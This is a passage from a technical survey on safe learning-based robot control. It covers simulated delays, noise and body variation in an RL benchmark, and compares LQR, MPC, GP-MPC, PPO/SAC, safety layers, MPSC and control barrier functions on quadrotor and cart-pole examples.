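The suite creates a delay with a buffer, a queue between the policy and the plant. For an action delay of three steps, the queue holds three inputs. At every step the policy's new input joins the back of the queue and the oldest one goes to the motors. An observation delay holds back the sensor readings in the same way, and a reward delay holds back the reward. With a delay of n steps, the control loop becomes

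xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ₋ₙ) for an action delay

yₖ = xₖ₋ₙ for an observation delay

At 50 hertz, three steps last 60 milliseconds. If sensor readings arrive three steps late, a robot moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second is 12 centimetres closer to it than the latest reading shows. If actions are also delayed by three steps, the robot travels 24 centimetres between the reading and the response.

Delay can also destabilize a controller that works well without it. For example, a standard stability calculation shows that the PD rule for the 27-gram quadrotor, even with the correct mass, becomes unstable once the total delay reaches about 0.2 seconds, or ten steps at 50 hertz. The quadrotor then swings up and down further and further, because each correction is based on its height and speed a fifth of a second earlier.

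*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many ordinary simulators advance the physics only after the policy has returned its control input. Simulated time stops while the policy computes, so even a very slow policy seems to respond immediately.

A buffer also has to be long enough for the delay the researcher wants. In *Alpha* (2026), a test of robot-arm planners based on large language models, the requested sensor lag rose from 0.56 to 1.5 seconds. The buffer held only 0.5 seconds of history, so that was the lag in every run. Both planners succeeded in all 15 episodes, but that is no evidence that they could cope with a lag of 1.5 seconds.

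### Why the latest reading is no longer enough

Delay breaks the Markov property, the standard RL assumption that earlier states and inputs don't matter once the current ones are known. Suppose the vertical quadrotor is at rest at one metre, with three thrusts waiting in the queue. It is about to climb if all three are above hover thrust, and to sink if all three are below. Its height and speed are the same in both cases, so a policy that receives only those has to choose the same thrust, although the cases need different ones.

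The remedy is to add the recent inputs to the state. For an observation delay of Δ steps, Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, write this augmented state as

(xₖ₋Δ, uₖ₋Δ, …, uₖ₋₁)

which is the last state the policy has seen and every input since then. The augmented state has the Markov property again, so standard RL algorithms work on it. A controller with a good model can use the same list to calculate where the plant is now. If the inputs are late too, the list has to cover both delays added together.

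The drawback is that the state gets larger. If the quadrotor had ten possible thrusts, a three-step delay would multiply the number of possible states by 1,000, and a nine-step delay by a billion. Real inputs vary continuously, so in practice the policy gets more numbers to learn from. With three-step delays on both inputs and readings, the humanoid's policy needs another 6 × 21 = 126 numbers on top of its 67 observations.

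Lee and colleagues shrink the problem by merging augmented states that imply the same current state. On a grid, for example, stepping left then right usually leads to the same square as stepping right then left. If the plant's motion has no randomness, the merged problem has no more states than the original problem without delay, and merging doesn't make the best policy any worse. With randomness, the merging is only approximate, but they prove a limit on how much performance is lost. On simulated robots, their method beat strong methods that use the full augmented state, especially with long delays.

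*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) surveys the alternatives. A recurrent network has an internal memory, so it can learn which past readings and inputs matter, but it is harder to train. Other methods predict the current state with a model, train on randomly varied delays, or add explicit safety constraints.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) compares three ways of handling delayed sensor readings on simulated robot-arm tasks. A policy that treated the latest reading as current did well under short delays, but its success rate fell quickly as they grew. A policy that sent zero inputs until a new reading arrived failed most tasks even under short delays. (A quadrotor couldn't wait like this, because it would fall without thrust.) The paper's method, which learns a model that accounts for the delays, kept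 a high success rate.

### Noise, stuck sensors and slow computation

Like safe-control-gym, the suite can add white noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the inputs and observations. The researcher sets one standard deviation for all the observations, so the error in a position in metres is typically the same numerical size as the error in a speed in radians per second.

Sensors can also fail temporarily. A stuck sensor repeats its last value, and a dropped one returns zero. The researcher sets the probability of a fault and how many steps it lasts, and each number in the observation fails independently. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that both faults significantly reduced performance, but that occasional stuck readings did less harm than occasional dropped ones. This is probably because a value from a few steps ago is usually close to the truth, while zero may be far from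 it. Zero can also look like a valid reading, such as a tilt sensor's reading when the robot is perfectly upright.

*An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) tested similar faults on a single sensor. The performance of SAC, a common RL algorithm, fell rapidly with noise or a failed sensor, though training with noise reduced this drop. Simple oscillators that move the joints in a fixed rhythm were unaffected because they use no sensors, but they performed worse when something pushed the robot.

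The suite models two effects of slow computation separately. If the policy takes a long time to compute each input, the input arrives late, which the suite represents as an action delay. If the computer can't process every observation, the policy computes fewer inputs per second, which the suite represents by repeating each input for k steps. At a control rate of 50 hertz, k = 3 means the policy computes a new input about 17 times per second.

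Performance generally fell as k increased. The quadruped coped better than the cart-pole and the walker, although it has more inputs and observations than either. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues think this is because a four-legged body is naturally stable, so an outdated input does less harm.

### Bodies that change between episodes

The suite can also change the robot's body or surroundings. Uniform variation is ordinary domain randomization. With cyclic variation, the value of the changed property rises by small random amounts from one episode to the next until it reaches its upper limit, then returns to its lower limit. This imitates a part that wears out until someone replaces it. Because the change is gradual, an algorithm that keeps learning could in principle adapt to it.

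Wider ranges slowed learning under both schemes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also trained D4PG, one of their two RL algorithms, on an unchanged body and then altered the body. In many cases the policy failed completely.

Some of the ranges are hard to match to any real machine. At the benchmark's hard level, the cart-pole's pole varies from 0.5 to 2.3 times its normal length, and the quadruped's shins can be 5.6 times as long as normal. The humanoid's joint damping, which resists movement, has a listed default of 0.1, but even the easy range runs from 0.6 to 0.8, at least six times the default.

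### Late inputs and late rewards

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested each challenge with two strong RL algorithms. D4PG learns a policy that always gives the same input for the same observation, while DMPO learns one that picks its inputs partly at random. Both trained for 30,000 episodes on each of the four tasks, with five random seeds. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is 30 million steps, or about a week of continuous movement at 50 hertz. Scores are averaged over the last 100 episodes of training. The delays were present throughout training, so the algorithms could adapt to them.

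Delaying the inputs or the observations by up to 20 steps reduced performance quickly, and the two kinds of delay had similar effects. On most tasks, reward delays had to reach about 100 steps before the score dropped significantly. The humanoid was the exception, and its performance fell quickly when rewards came late.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues explain that an algorithm can still trace a late reward back to the input that earned it, although this is harder for a complicated body. A late reward affects only learning, because the policy doesn't need the reward to choose its next input, whereas a late observation affects every input for as long as the robot runs. Reward delay therefore no longer matters for a policy that has finished training before it reaches a real robot.

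### All the challenges at once

The suite's combined benchmark applies most of the challenges together, at three levels:

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action delay (steps) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Observation delay (steps) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Reward delay (steps) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Steps per chosen input | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Noise in inputs and observations (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
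| Stuck sensors, and separately dropped sensors | 1% chance, 1 step | 5% chance, 5 steps | 10% chance, 10 steps |
| Pole length, cart-pole only | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 |
| Meaningless extra observations | 10 | 20 | 50 |

The total delay at the medium level is 12 steps, which at 50 hertz would already be enough to destabilize the quadrotor's PD controller. If every working sensor has the stated chance of failing at each step, each of the two sensor faults affects a reading about half the time at the hard level. The inputs in these tasks range from −1 to 1, so a noise standard deviation of 1.0 equals the size of the strongest possible command.

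When the challenges were combined, D4PG's score on the cart-pole fell from 860 without challenges to 482 at the easy level, 175 at medium and 108 at hard. On the humanoid it fell from 934 to 103 at easy and about 1 at medium and hard. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the combined task surprisingly difficult, because the algorithms still came close to their best scores with the easy version of any single challenge.

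The paper also acknowledges that its two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, are naive baselines not designed for these challenges. Both used networks without a memory, and nothing in the reported setup gives them the recent control inputs. At the easy level, six of these inputs take effect between the last reading and the next command. Part of the fall in performance therefore probably reflects missing information, which more training with the same observations could not supply.

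### Later scores

Two later algorithms did better. STACX, from *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2020), adjusts some of its own learning settings during training. Sampled MuZero, from *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021), learns a model of the plant and uses it to compare possible inputs before choosing one. For these tasks it also had an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Its scores appear to be the best published for the combined benchmark. The table gives the easy, medium and hard scores in that order:

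| Algorithm | Cart-pole | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D4PG, no challenges | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| D4PG | 482 / 175 / 108 | 514 / 75 / 60 | 788 / 268 / 281 | 103 / 1 / 1 |
| DMPO | 464 / 156 / 138 | 474 / 65 / 63 | 568 / 180 / 145 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| STACX | 734 / 399 / 135 | 488 / 94 / 58 | 866 / 466 / 352 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Sampled MuZero | 861 / 517 / 245 | 960 / 449 / 71 | 987 / 946 / 348 | 289 / 109 / 1 |

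At the easy level, Sampled MuZero nearly matched D4PG's undisturbed scores on every body except the humanoid. At the hard level, no algorithm scored above 352 on any task. The comparison doesn't show how much of Sampled MuZero's advantage came from planning and how much from memory, which D4PG and DMPO lacked.

Sampled MuZero also benefits because the benchmark does not account for the computing time it needs to plan before every step. The action delay at each level is the same for every algorithm, so a planner that needs 100 milliseconds per input and a small network that needs one millisecond face the same simulated delay, although the planner would act later on a robot.

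The combined benchmark leaves out the suite's constraints, so these scores don't measure how safely the policies behaved. A cart-pole policy could score 861 and still run past the limits of its track.

Few researchers seem to have continued with the combined tasks. The review *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (2021) found that most studies dealt with one challenge at a time and few went on to a real system. The code in Google Research's *Real-World RL Benchmark Suite* (2020) did not change between August 2020 and March 2025. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer suite with similar aims, on which standard RL algorithms compete well with rule-based controllers.

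### Did anyone measure these delays on a robot?

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say that the suite's list of challenges comes from their own and their collaborators' experience with real systems, but they report no robot measurements behind the settings, which apparently weren't matched to hardware. They calibrated the settings against learning algorithms instead. They tried a range of values for each challenge, observed how D4PG and DMPO performed, and chose three levels from that range. In *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*, Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold (2020) write that they defined the default changes to the simulated bodies "to handicap the learning capabilities of state-of-the-art learning algorithms".

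This is a reasonable way to build a test that separates good algorithms from bad ones, but it means "easy" and "hard" don't correspond to any particular machine. The suite also sets delays in steps, so converting them to milliseconds requires knowing the control rate.

Other researchers have based their simulated delays on hardware. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) describes a flying robot that lands on wheels. Its policy transferred to the real robot only after training included motor dynamics and a 20-millisecond observation delay, which approximates the communication delay between its computers. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026), Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus sent wave-shaped commands to the motors of a 300-dollar walking robot, compared them with the measured movement and found that the motors lagged by 76 milliseconds. *Sim-to-real transfer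 of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) gives measurements for a hydraulic vehicle with even longer delays.

| Machine | Source of delay | Delay | Steps at 50 Hz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flying robot with wheels | observations | about 20 ms | 1 |
| Low-cost walking robot | motors | 76 ms | about 4 |
| Hydraulic vehicle | suspension | 100–200 ms | 5–10 |
| Hydraulic vehicle | throttle | 200–700 ms | 10–35 |

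The suite's settings of three, six and nine steps in each direction are therefore plausible for some machines. At 50 hertz, though, even the easy level's delay is longer than the flying robot's, and the hard level's delay is shorter than that of the vehicle's throttle. The number of steps also depends on the control rate. The walking robot runs at 25 hertz rather than 50, so its delay is only about two steps.

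Real delays also vary from one step to the next, while each delay in the suite is a fixed whole number of steps. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* advises engineers to measure the delay and its variation on the robot and reproduce them in simulation. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026), a policy trained in simulation with varying delays ran on a real robot arm with delays of 90 to 290 milliseconds and no further training, although its tracking error was larger than in simulation.

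Weddington and colleagues also measured sensor noise, and their results don't match any single level in the suite. The noise in the joint angles had a standard deviation of 0.101 radians, almost exactly the easy setting. For joint speeds, it was 3.17 radians per second, more than three times the hard setting, because the robot has no speed sensor. It calculates speed from two angle readings 0.04 seconds apart, and dividing by such a short time magnifies their errors. In simulation, once the noise in the joint readings passed about 0.2, the robot walked better without those readings. On the real robot, Weddington and colleagues therefore replaced the measured speeds with zeros, which the suite would treat as a dropped sensor.

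## How the competing controllers work

Noise, delays and model errors affect each controller differently, depending on what it computes at each step and the assumptions behind its design. Yuan and colleagues include controllers from both control theory and reinforcement learning in safe-control-gym, along with safety filters that correct another controller's commands.

### LQR: a feedback rule worked out in advance

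The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) needs a linear model of the plant and the weights Q and R of the quadratic cost. The model is

xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ

where x and u are the differences from the target state and the reference input. LQR turns this into a fixed feedback rule:

uₖ = −K xₖ, with K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA

The matrix P solves the Riccati equation, and ½xᵀPx is the total cost still to come from state x. P and K are computed before the flight, so during the flight the controller only multiplies the state by K.

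With LQR, the engineer chooses weights for how much each error matters and calculates the gains from them. For the vertical quadrotor, weights of 100 on the height error, 20 on the speed and 1 on the extra acceleration give gains of 10 and 6.3 if the controller acts continuously, the same as in the PD rule for the 27-gram quadrotor. At 50 steps per second, the gains are slightly lower.

If the model is exact and the inputs have no limits, no other controller achieves a lower quadratic cost, and the plant always returns to its target. But real motors can't produce negative thrust, and with these gains the controller commands it when a quadrotor is at rest more than 98 centimetres above its target. The calculation also doesn't include the ceiling.

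For the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor, LQR relies on a linear approximation around the target, so its guarantees hold only near that target. Iterative LQR (iLQR) improves on this by simulating a run, approximating the equations along that path, correcting the inputs and repeating. Engineers can also estimate the linear model's matrices, A and B, from data, but Schoellig and colleagues warn that this can take many measurements even when the system is linear.

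### Linear and nonlinear MPC

MPC brings the constraints into the calculation. At every control step it takes the measured state as x₀ and solves

minimize over u₀, …, uₙ₋₁: Σ ℓ(xᵢ, uᵢ) + ℓₙ(xₙ)

subject to, for every planned step, xᵢ₊₁ = f̄(xᵢ, uᵢ) and c(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0, with xₙ in a terminal set

Here ℓ is the quadratic cost of one step, ℓₙ is a cost on the final state, f̄ is the prior model and n is the horizon, the number of steps in the plan. With a horizon of 20 steps, the planar quadrotor's controller has to choose 40 thrusts at once, and at 50 hertz it has 20 milliseconds to do so.

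Linear MPC replaces f̄ with the linear approximation that LQR uses. If the constraints are also linear, the problem becomes a quadratic program, which has a quadratic cost and linear constraints. Solvers quickly find the optimal plan for this problem.

Nonlinear MPC keeps the full equations of motion, so its predictions are more accurate than those of linear MPC. For example, after half a second at hover thrust and a tilt of 30 degrees, the planar quadrotor is 16 centimetres lower than linear MPC predicts. However, the nonlinear solver takes longer and may stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

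Sometimes no plan satisfies the constraints. Suppose the vertical quadrotor is 40 centimetres below the ceiling and climbing at 3 metres per second. Even with its motors off, it needs 46 centimetres to stop, so a collision is certain. A short horizon can let the quadrotor get into this position. A plan of five steps covers a tenth of a second, during which the quadrotor rises at most 30 centimetres if it doesn't accelerate. The plan therefore contains no violation, and the controller brakes too late.

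The terminal set prevents this. It contains only states from which a simple known controller can satisfy the constraints forever, such as hovering at rest below the ceiling. Every plan must end in this set. If the plant moves exactly as the model predicts, a valid plan exists at the next step: the rest of the old plan, followed by one step of the simple controller. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

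Hard constraints can leave the controller with no feasible plan when the model is wrong, and the usual remedy is to make them soft. Schoellig and colleagues explain that a large enough penalty proportional to the violation gives the same plan as the hard constraint whenever a compliant plan exists, at least for convex problems such as linear MPC. The controller then plans a violation only when no compliant plan exists.

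Robust MPC instead leaves a margin for the error. In the tube-based version that Brunke and colleagues describe, a feedback rule keeps the real plant within a fixed distance of the planned path for every disturbance up to a known bound. If that distance is three centimetres, the planner lowers its ceiling from 1.5 metres to 1.47. The guarantee then covers the real plant, but planning for the worst case makes the controller conservative.

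### GP-MPC: a margin that depends on the data

GP-MPC learns the error in the prior model and adjusts the margin to how well it has learned it. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, on which safe-control-gym bases its version, combine a known model with a learned correction:

xₖ₊₁ = f̄(xₖ, uₖ) + e(xₖ, uₖ) + wₖ

The function e is the residual, the part of the motion that the prior model misses, and w is noise. Subtracting the model's prediction from the actual next state gives one measurement of the residual for each recorded step.

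A Gaussian process turns these measurements into a prediction with a standard deviation. It assumes that similar states and inputs have similar residuals, and a function called the kernel sets how quickly this similarity decreases as the states and inputs grow further apart.

Take the 27-gram quadrotor with the 30-gram model again. At a thrust of 0.265 newtons it accelerates upward by 0.98 metres per second squared more than the model predicts. Before the flight, the Gaussian process predicts a residual of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. After one measurement at this thrust, with a noise of 0.1, its predictions are:

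| Thrust | Correlation with the measured point | Predicted residual (m/s²) | Standard deviation (m/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same thrust | 1 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Somewhat different | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Very different | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Far from the data, the controller falls back on the prior model with a wide margin. However, the true residual at full thrust is about 2.2, more than two standard deviations from the predicted value of zero. The Gaussian process is overconfident there because its initial standard deviation was too small for this quadrotor. Schoellig and colleagues show the same weakness in a 2026 terrain-profile example, where unsuitable kernel settings produced wrong and overconfident predictions.

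The planner carries the uncertainty forward through each step of the plan. If μ is the predicted height and σ its standard deviation, the ceiling constraint becomes

μ ≤ 1.5 − φ⁻¹(p) σ

where φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations needed for a probability p of staying below the ceiling. For p = 97.7 percent, it is 2. Suppose the learned model has an uncertainty of 0.3 metres per second squared in the acceleration, and whatever error it makes stays the same throughout the plan:

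| Time ahead | Standard deviation of the height | Highest permitted prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 s | 0.6 cm | 1.488 m |
| 0.4 s | 2.4 cm | 1.452 m |
| 0.6 s | 5.4 cm | 1.392 m |

More data near the planned path lowers σ and restores some of this height. Hewing and colleagues also assume in their predictions that a feedback rule will correct part of the error. Without that assumption, the uncertainty can grow so fast that the controller becomes needlessly cautious.

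The calculation depends heavily on how errors at different steps are correlated. Schoellig and colleagues mention that some versions ignore the correlation between successive predictions. If the errors in the example were independent at each of the 50 steps per second, most would cancel, and the standard deviation after 0.6 seconds would be 1.1 centimetres instead of 5.4. The planner would then permit a height of 1.477 metres. That margin is far too small if the mass is wrong, because a wrong mass causes the same error at every step.

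Hewing and colleagues say they chose approximations that need little computation "at the cost of strict guarantees". Their chance constraint is therefore approximate, and it applies to each limit at each step rather than to the whole flight. *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes this cautious form from a simpler one that uses only the predicted mean. The simpler form corrects the model but leaves no margin, so results reported for "GP-MPC" in two papers may come from controllers with quite different safety properties.

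Computing time limits how much data the controller can use. The time needed for each uncertainty prediction grows with the square of the number of measurements, and the time needed to fit the model grows with the cube. For a simulated underwater vehicle, Hewing and colleagues kept only 30 measurements and discarded the oldest whenever they added a new one. For miniature race cars, they summarized the data with a few points near the planned path, which let the controller run every 20 milliseconds.

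### PPO and SAC

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) receive only observations and rewards, not a model. In both, the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over control inputs. For the quadrotor, this might be a bell curve centred on one thrust value.

Like the algorithms in Gronauer's comparison, PPO learns from one batch of flights at a time, making thrusts more likely if they led to more reward than expected. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, the training objective gives no further credit once a thrust's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, typically 20 percent. PPO then discards the batch and collects a new one.

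SAC stores every step and reuses old steps in training, so it often needs fewer new ones than PPO. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward from each input in each state. The policy learns to choose inputs with high estimates, and a bonus for randomness encourages exploration.

After training, computing an input takes one pass through the network, which is usually much faster than solving an MPC problem.

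Neither algorithm guarantees that the quadrotor stays below the ceiling. Both maximize expected reward, so the ceiling affects training only through a penalty, and nothing checks a thrust command before it reaches the motors. The networks also have to choose a thrust in states that were rare or absent in training. If the quadrotor always approached the ceiling slowly in training, its response to a fast climb is untested. Lagrangian methods add a limit on ceiling violations, but it applies only to the average violation.

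Yuan and colleagues say that their implementations of PPO and SAC guarantee neither constraint satisfaction nor robustness beyond the conditions to which the networks happen to generalize. In their 2026 overview of method families, Schoellig and colleagues still list the guarantees of model-free RL as "none intrinsic" and call these methods extremely data hungry.

### A safety layer learned from random inputs

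One way to protect such a policy is to correct each input before it reaches the plant. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, do this without equations of motion. They first let the robot act at random for 1,000 episodes and train a small network g to predict how the input changes a safety signal, such as a position:

signal at the next step ≈ signal now + g(x)ᵀu

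The safety layer then finds the input closest to the policy's proposal that keeps the predicted signal at or below its limit C. If at most one constraint matters at a time, the answer is a short formula:

u* = u_proposed − λg, with λ = max(0, (signal + gᵀu_proposed − C)/gᵀg)

Suppose a ball is at 0.85 metres, its limit is 0.9, and the input is its speed. If g is 0.1 seconds and the policy proposes 0.8 metres per second, the predicted position is 0.93. The formula gives λ = 0.03/0.01 = 3 and a corrected speed of 0.5 metres per second, which takes the ball exactly to 0.9.

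This works well when the input sets the speed directly. When the input is a force, the system has momentum and can keep moving at zero input, but the formula has no term for that movement. For example, if zero input means hover thrust, the formula predicts that a climbing quadrotor will stay at its current height unless the thrust changes. The safety layer therefore acts only when the quadrotor is almost at the limit.

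Dalal and colleagues therefore set the limit inside the real one. For a simulated spaceship in a corridor of width 1, they left a gap of 0.05 on each side. For the quadrotor, a gap of five centimetres would be enough only for climbs of up to about one metre per second, because a quadrotor climbing faster needs more than five centimetres to stop, even with the motors off.

The safety layer prevented every violation in four simulated tasks, but that result depends on the slack and the training data. Holding one random input for a whole episode made the network predict the signal more accurately, yet the layer protected the robot less well. Low prediction error is therefore not a reliable sign that the layer will work.

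### Model predictive safety certification

Model predictive safety certification (MPSC) looks further ahead than one step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, keep the constraints of an MPC problem but replace its cost with the distance between the applied input and the policy's proposal. At each control step:

1. The policy proposes an input.
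2. The filter searches for a plan that starts as close as possible to this input, respects the tightened constraints and ends in a safe terminal set.
3. If it finds one, it applies the first input and stores the rest of the plan.
4. If it finds none, it applies the next input from the stored plan, with a feedback correction for any deviation.
5. If the stored plan runs out, the terminal set's own controller takes over.

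The terminal set can be small. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) gives the neighbourhood of a stable steady state as an example, which for the quadrotor could be the states near a hover below the ceiling.

The filter has to interfere little, even with a policy that always proposes full thrust. If the 27-gram quadrotor starts at rest at one metre, the model is perfect and the horizon is long enough, the filter lets it accelerate to a height of about 1.22 metres and a speed of 2.3 metres per second. The filter then cuts the motors, and the quadrotor comes to rest just below 1.5 metres.

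That stop takes 12 control steps. If the horizon is only five steps and every plan has to end at rest, the filter must hold the climb below about 0.8 metres per second, even far below the ceiling. The filter is still safe with a short horizon, but it interferes when there is no danger. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) names short horizons and model uncertainty as the main causes of such unnecessary interventions. The paper's version of the filter uses flight data to narrow the uncertainty and old backup plans to enlarge the terminal set.

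Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the constraints hold at every future step, whatever the policy proposes. The proof requires a linear model, a known bound on the disturbance, exact measurements of the full state and a starting point inside the safe set. It also covers a nonlinear plant if the linear model's error always stays within the bound. A quadrotor that tilts a lot would need a large bound and therefore large margins.

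With a nonlinear model, the filter has to solve a problem about as hard as nonlinear MPC at every step. Schoellig and colleagues describe a simpler alternative, model predictive shielding, which simulates one fixed backup policy and checks whether it would keep the plant safe. This avoids searching for a plan, but it rejects inputs that would have been safe with a better backup policy.

### Control barrier functions

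A control barrier function replaces the plan with a single condition on the next input. The engineer chooses a function h that is positive at safe states, zero on the boundary and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require the input to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that increases with h and is zero at h = 0. In the simplest version it is just a positive number times h. The plant may approach the boundary quickly while h is large, but it has to slow down as h shrinks, and at h = 0 it may not go any further.

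The filter then solves a quadratic program at each step:

minimize over u: ½(u − u_proposed)²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

A vehicle at distance D from a wall is approaching it at speed v. The input u is the vehicle's acceleration towards the wall, and its brakes can decelerate it at up to a = 6 metres per second squared. Choosing h = D does not work because the rate of change of h is then −v, which does not contain u, so the condition places no limit on the input.

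Ames and colleagues describe a construction that solves this. The engineer picks a backup manoeuvre, here full braking, and defines h as the smallest distance to the wall that would remain during it:

h = D − v²/(2a)

This is the distance left after an emergency stop. Because D shrinks at rate v and v changes at rate u, the rate of change of h is −v − vu/a. Substituting this into the condition and solving for u gives

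u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With only one input and one upper limit, the solution of the quadratic program is the smaller of the proposal and this limit. Suppose the vehicle moves at 12 metres per second, α is 1 per second and the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. The vehicle needs 12 metres to stop, so:

| Distance to wall | h | Limit on u (m/s²) | Applied input (m/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
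| 40 m | 28 m | 8 | 1 (the proposal) |
| 24 m | 12 m | 0 | 0 (coast) |
| 18 m | 6 m | −3 | −3 (brake) |
| 12 m | 0 m | −6 | −6 (full braking) |

A larger α would let the vehicle continue undisturbed for longer and then brake harder.

The choice of h has to account for the limits of the brakes. For keeping a distance from a car ahead, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where τ is the minimum gap in seconds. If the car ahead is replaced by a wall and τ is 1 second, h is zero when the vehicle is 12 metres away and moving at 12 metres per second. The condition then requires a deceleration of 12 metres per second squared, twice what the brakes can deliver, so this h is not a valid barrier function for this vehicle at that speed.

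Ames and colleagues prove that the plant never leaves the safe set if the barrier function is valid and the model is exact. They also prove that the condition drives the plant back if noise pushes it out. This second guarantee requires inputs that are strong enough outside the set as well as inside it. Our vehicle's brakes are already fully on at the boundary, so it has no braking force to spare. If the brakes are worn and slow the vehicle at only 5 metres per second squared, a vehicle that starts braking 12 metres from the wall hits it at 4.9 metres per second.

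The proof also assumes the controller acts continuously. A controller running at 50 hertz holds each input for 0.02 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 24 centimetres. Schoellig and colleagues give a version for discrete steps, which limits how much the barrier function may fall at each step.

In safe-control-gym, the filter calculates the rate of change of h from the CasADi equations. Yuan and colleagues also use a version where a neural network learns the error in that rate from data. This can make up for a wrong mass or weak brakes, but the guarantee then depends on the network's accuracy.

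Finding a valid h is the hardest part. Schoellig and colleagues wrote in 2026 that constructing one is still difficult for nonlinear plants in general and that no tool automates it for all of them. Once an engineer has a valid h, using it takes little computation, even during training. In their cart-pole example, a barrier filter kept the cart within its limits while an RL algorithm learned, and the algorithm needed fewer trials than it did without the filter.

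### What each method needs and promises

| Method | Model | Data | Computing at each step | What it promises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LQR | linear | none | one matrix multiplication | stability and the lowest quadratic cost, if the model is exact and inputs have no limits; nothing about constraints |
| Linear MPC | linear | none | a quadratic program | constraints at every step, if the model is exact, the first plan exists and the terminal set is valid |
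| Nonlinear MPC | full equations | none | a harder, nonconvex problem | the same, if the solver also finds a valid plan in time |
| GP-MPC | prior model | recorded steps | a nonconvex problem that grows with the data | each constraint with a chosen probability at each step, approximately, if the predicted uncertainty is right |
| PPO and SAC | none | very many trials | one pass through a network | no constraint guarantee |
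| Safety layer | none | random trials | a few lines of arithmetic | constraints one step ahead, if the learned prediction is accurate, only one constraint is active and a safe input exists |
| MPSC | linear, with a bound on its error | none | a quadratic program, for linear constraints | constraints at every step, if the error stays within the bound and the plant starts in the safe set |
| Control barrier function | equations of motion and a valid barrier function | none, or recorded steps to correct the model | a small quadratic program | constraints at all times, if the model is exact, the inputs are strong enough and the controller acts continuously |

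## What comparisons of learning and predictive control have found

Yuan and colleagues ran most of these controllers on the same simulated tasks. Those that started from a model needed far less data than PPO and SAC and broke fewer limits while learning. In a 2023 drone-racing study, however, a policy trained by RL flew a real drone faster and more reliably than two forms of MPC. Much of this difference arises because the racing policy also benefited from an engineer's model, which was built into its training simulator, whereas PPO and SAC in safe-control-gym had to learn everything from the plant itself.

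### Starting from a wrong model

Yuan and colleagues tested LQR with two models, one with the true parameters and one, labeled "150%", with parameters 50 percent larger than the true values. GP-MPC started from the same wrong model and corrected it with data.

On the cart-pole, GP-MPC's motion closely matched that of LQR with the true parameters. LQR with the wrong parameters also kept the pole up, so the test was fairly easy. An upright pole on a stationary cart needs no force, whatever its mass, so a wrong model changes only how strongly the controller reacts when the pole leans. A quadrotor's hover thrust, however, depends on its mass. With the PD rule from the 27-gram example, a mass estimate 50 percent too high would leave the quadrotor hovering 33 centimetres above its reference.

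PPO and SAC also stabilized the cart-pole, but along quite different paths. Yuan and colleagues think this is because the RL reward differed from the quadratic cost. All the controllers could make the planar quadrotor follow a sine wave, although PPO and SAC added slow oscillations in its horizontal speed and tilt. GP-MPC avoided these oscillations by planning ahead.

### How much data each controller needed

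Before it had any data, GP-MPC performed at a level that the RL algorithms reached only after 400 to 1,000 seconds of simulated motion. It then converged to its best performance with roughly a tenth of that data. PPO and SAC eventually did about as well, but their performance fluctuated during training.

A thousand seconds is about 17 minutes, or 10,000 steps at the roughly 10 control steps per second used here. The saving hardly matters in simulation, because safe-control-gym can simulate that many steps in a minute or two, but it would matter a great deal on a real quadrotor, where those 17 minutes would include all the crashes of the early policies.

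Yuan and colleagues write that the advantage is "largely the result of knowing a reasonable a priori model", even an inaccurate one. A fairer test, which they did not run, would train PPO in a simulator built from the same inaccurate model and count only the data it then needed from the true plant. They also did not tune each controller carefully, and they say the results are not meant to show that one approach is superior.

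### Violations during and after learning

For the cart-pole, Yuan and colleagues plotted the fraction of time spent outside the limits against the amount of training data. GP-MPC and a control barrier function with a learned correction needed much less data than PPO with a safety layer to minimize their violations. After training, all three satisfied the constraints about equally well. Plain PPO also improved with training, presumably because a policy that holds the pole upright seldom comes near a limit, but it did not match GP-MPC or the barrier function.

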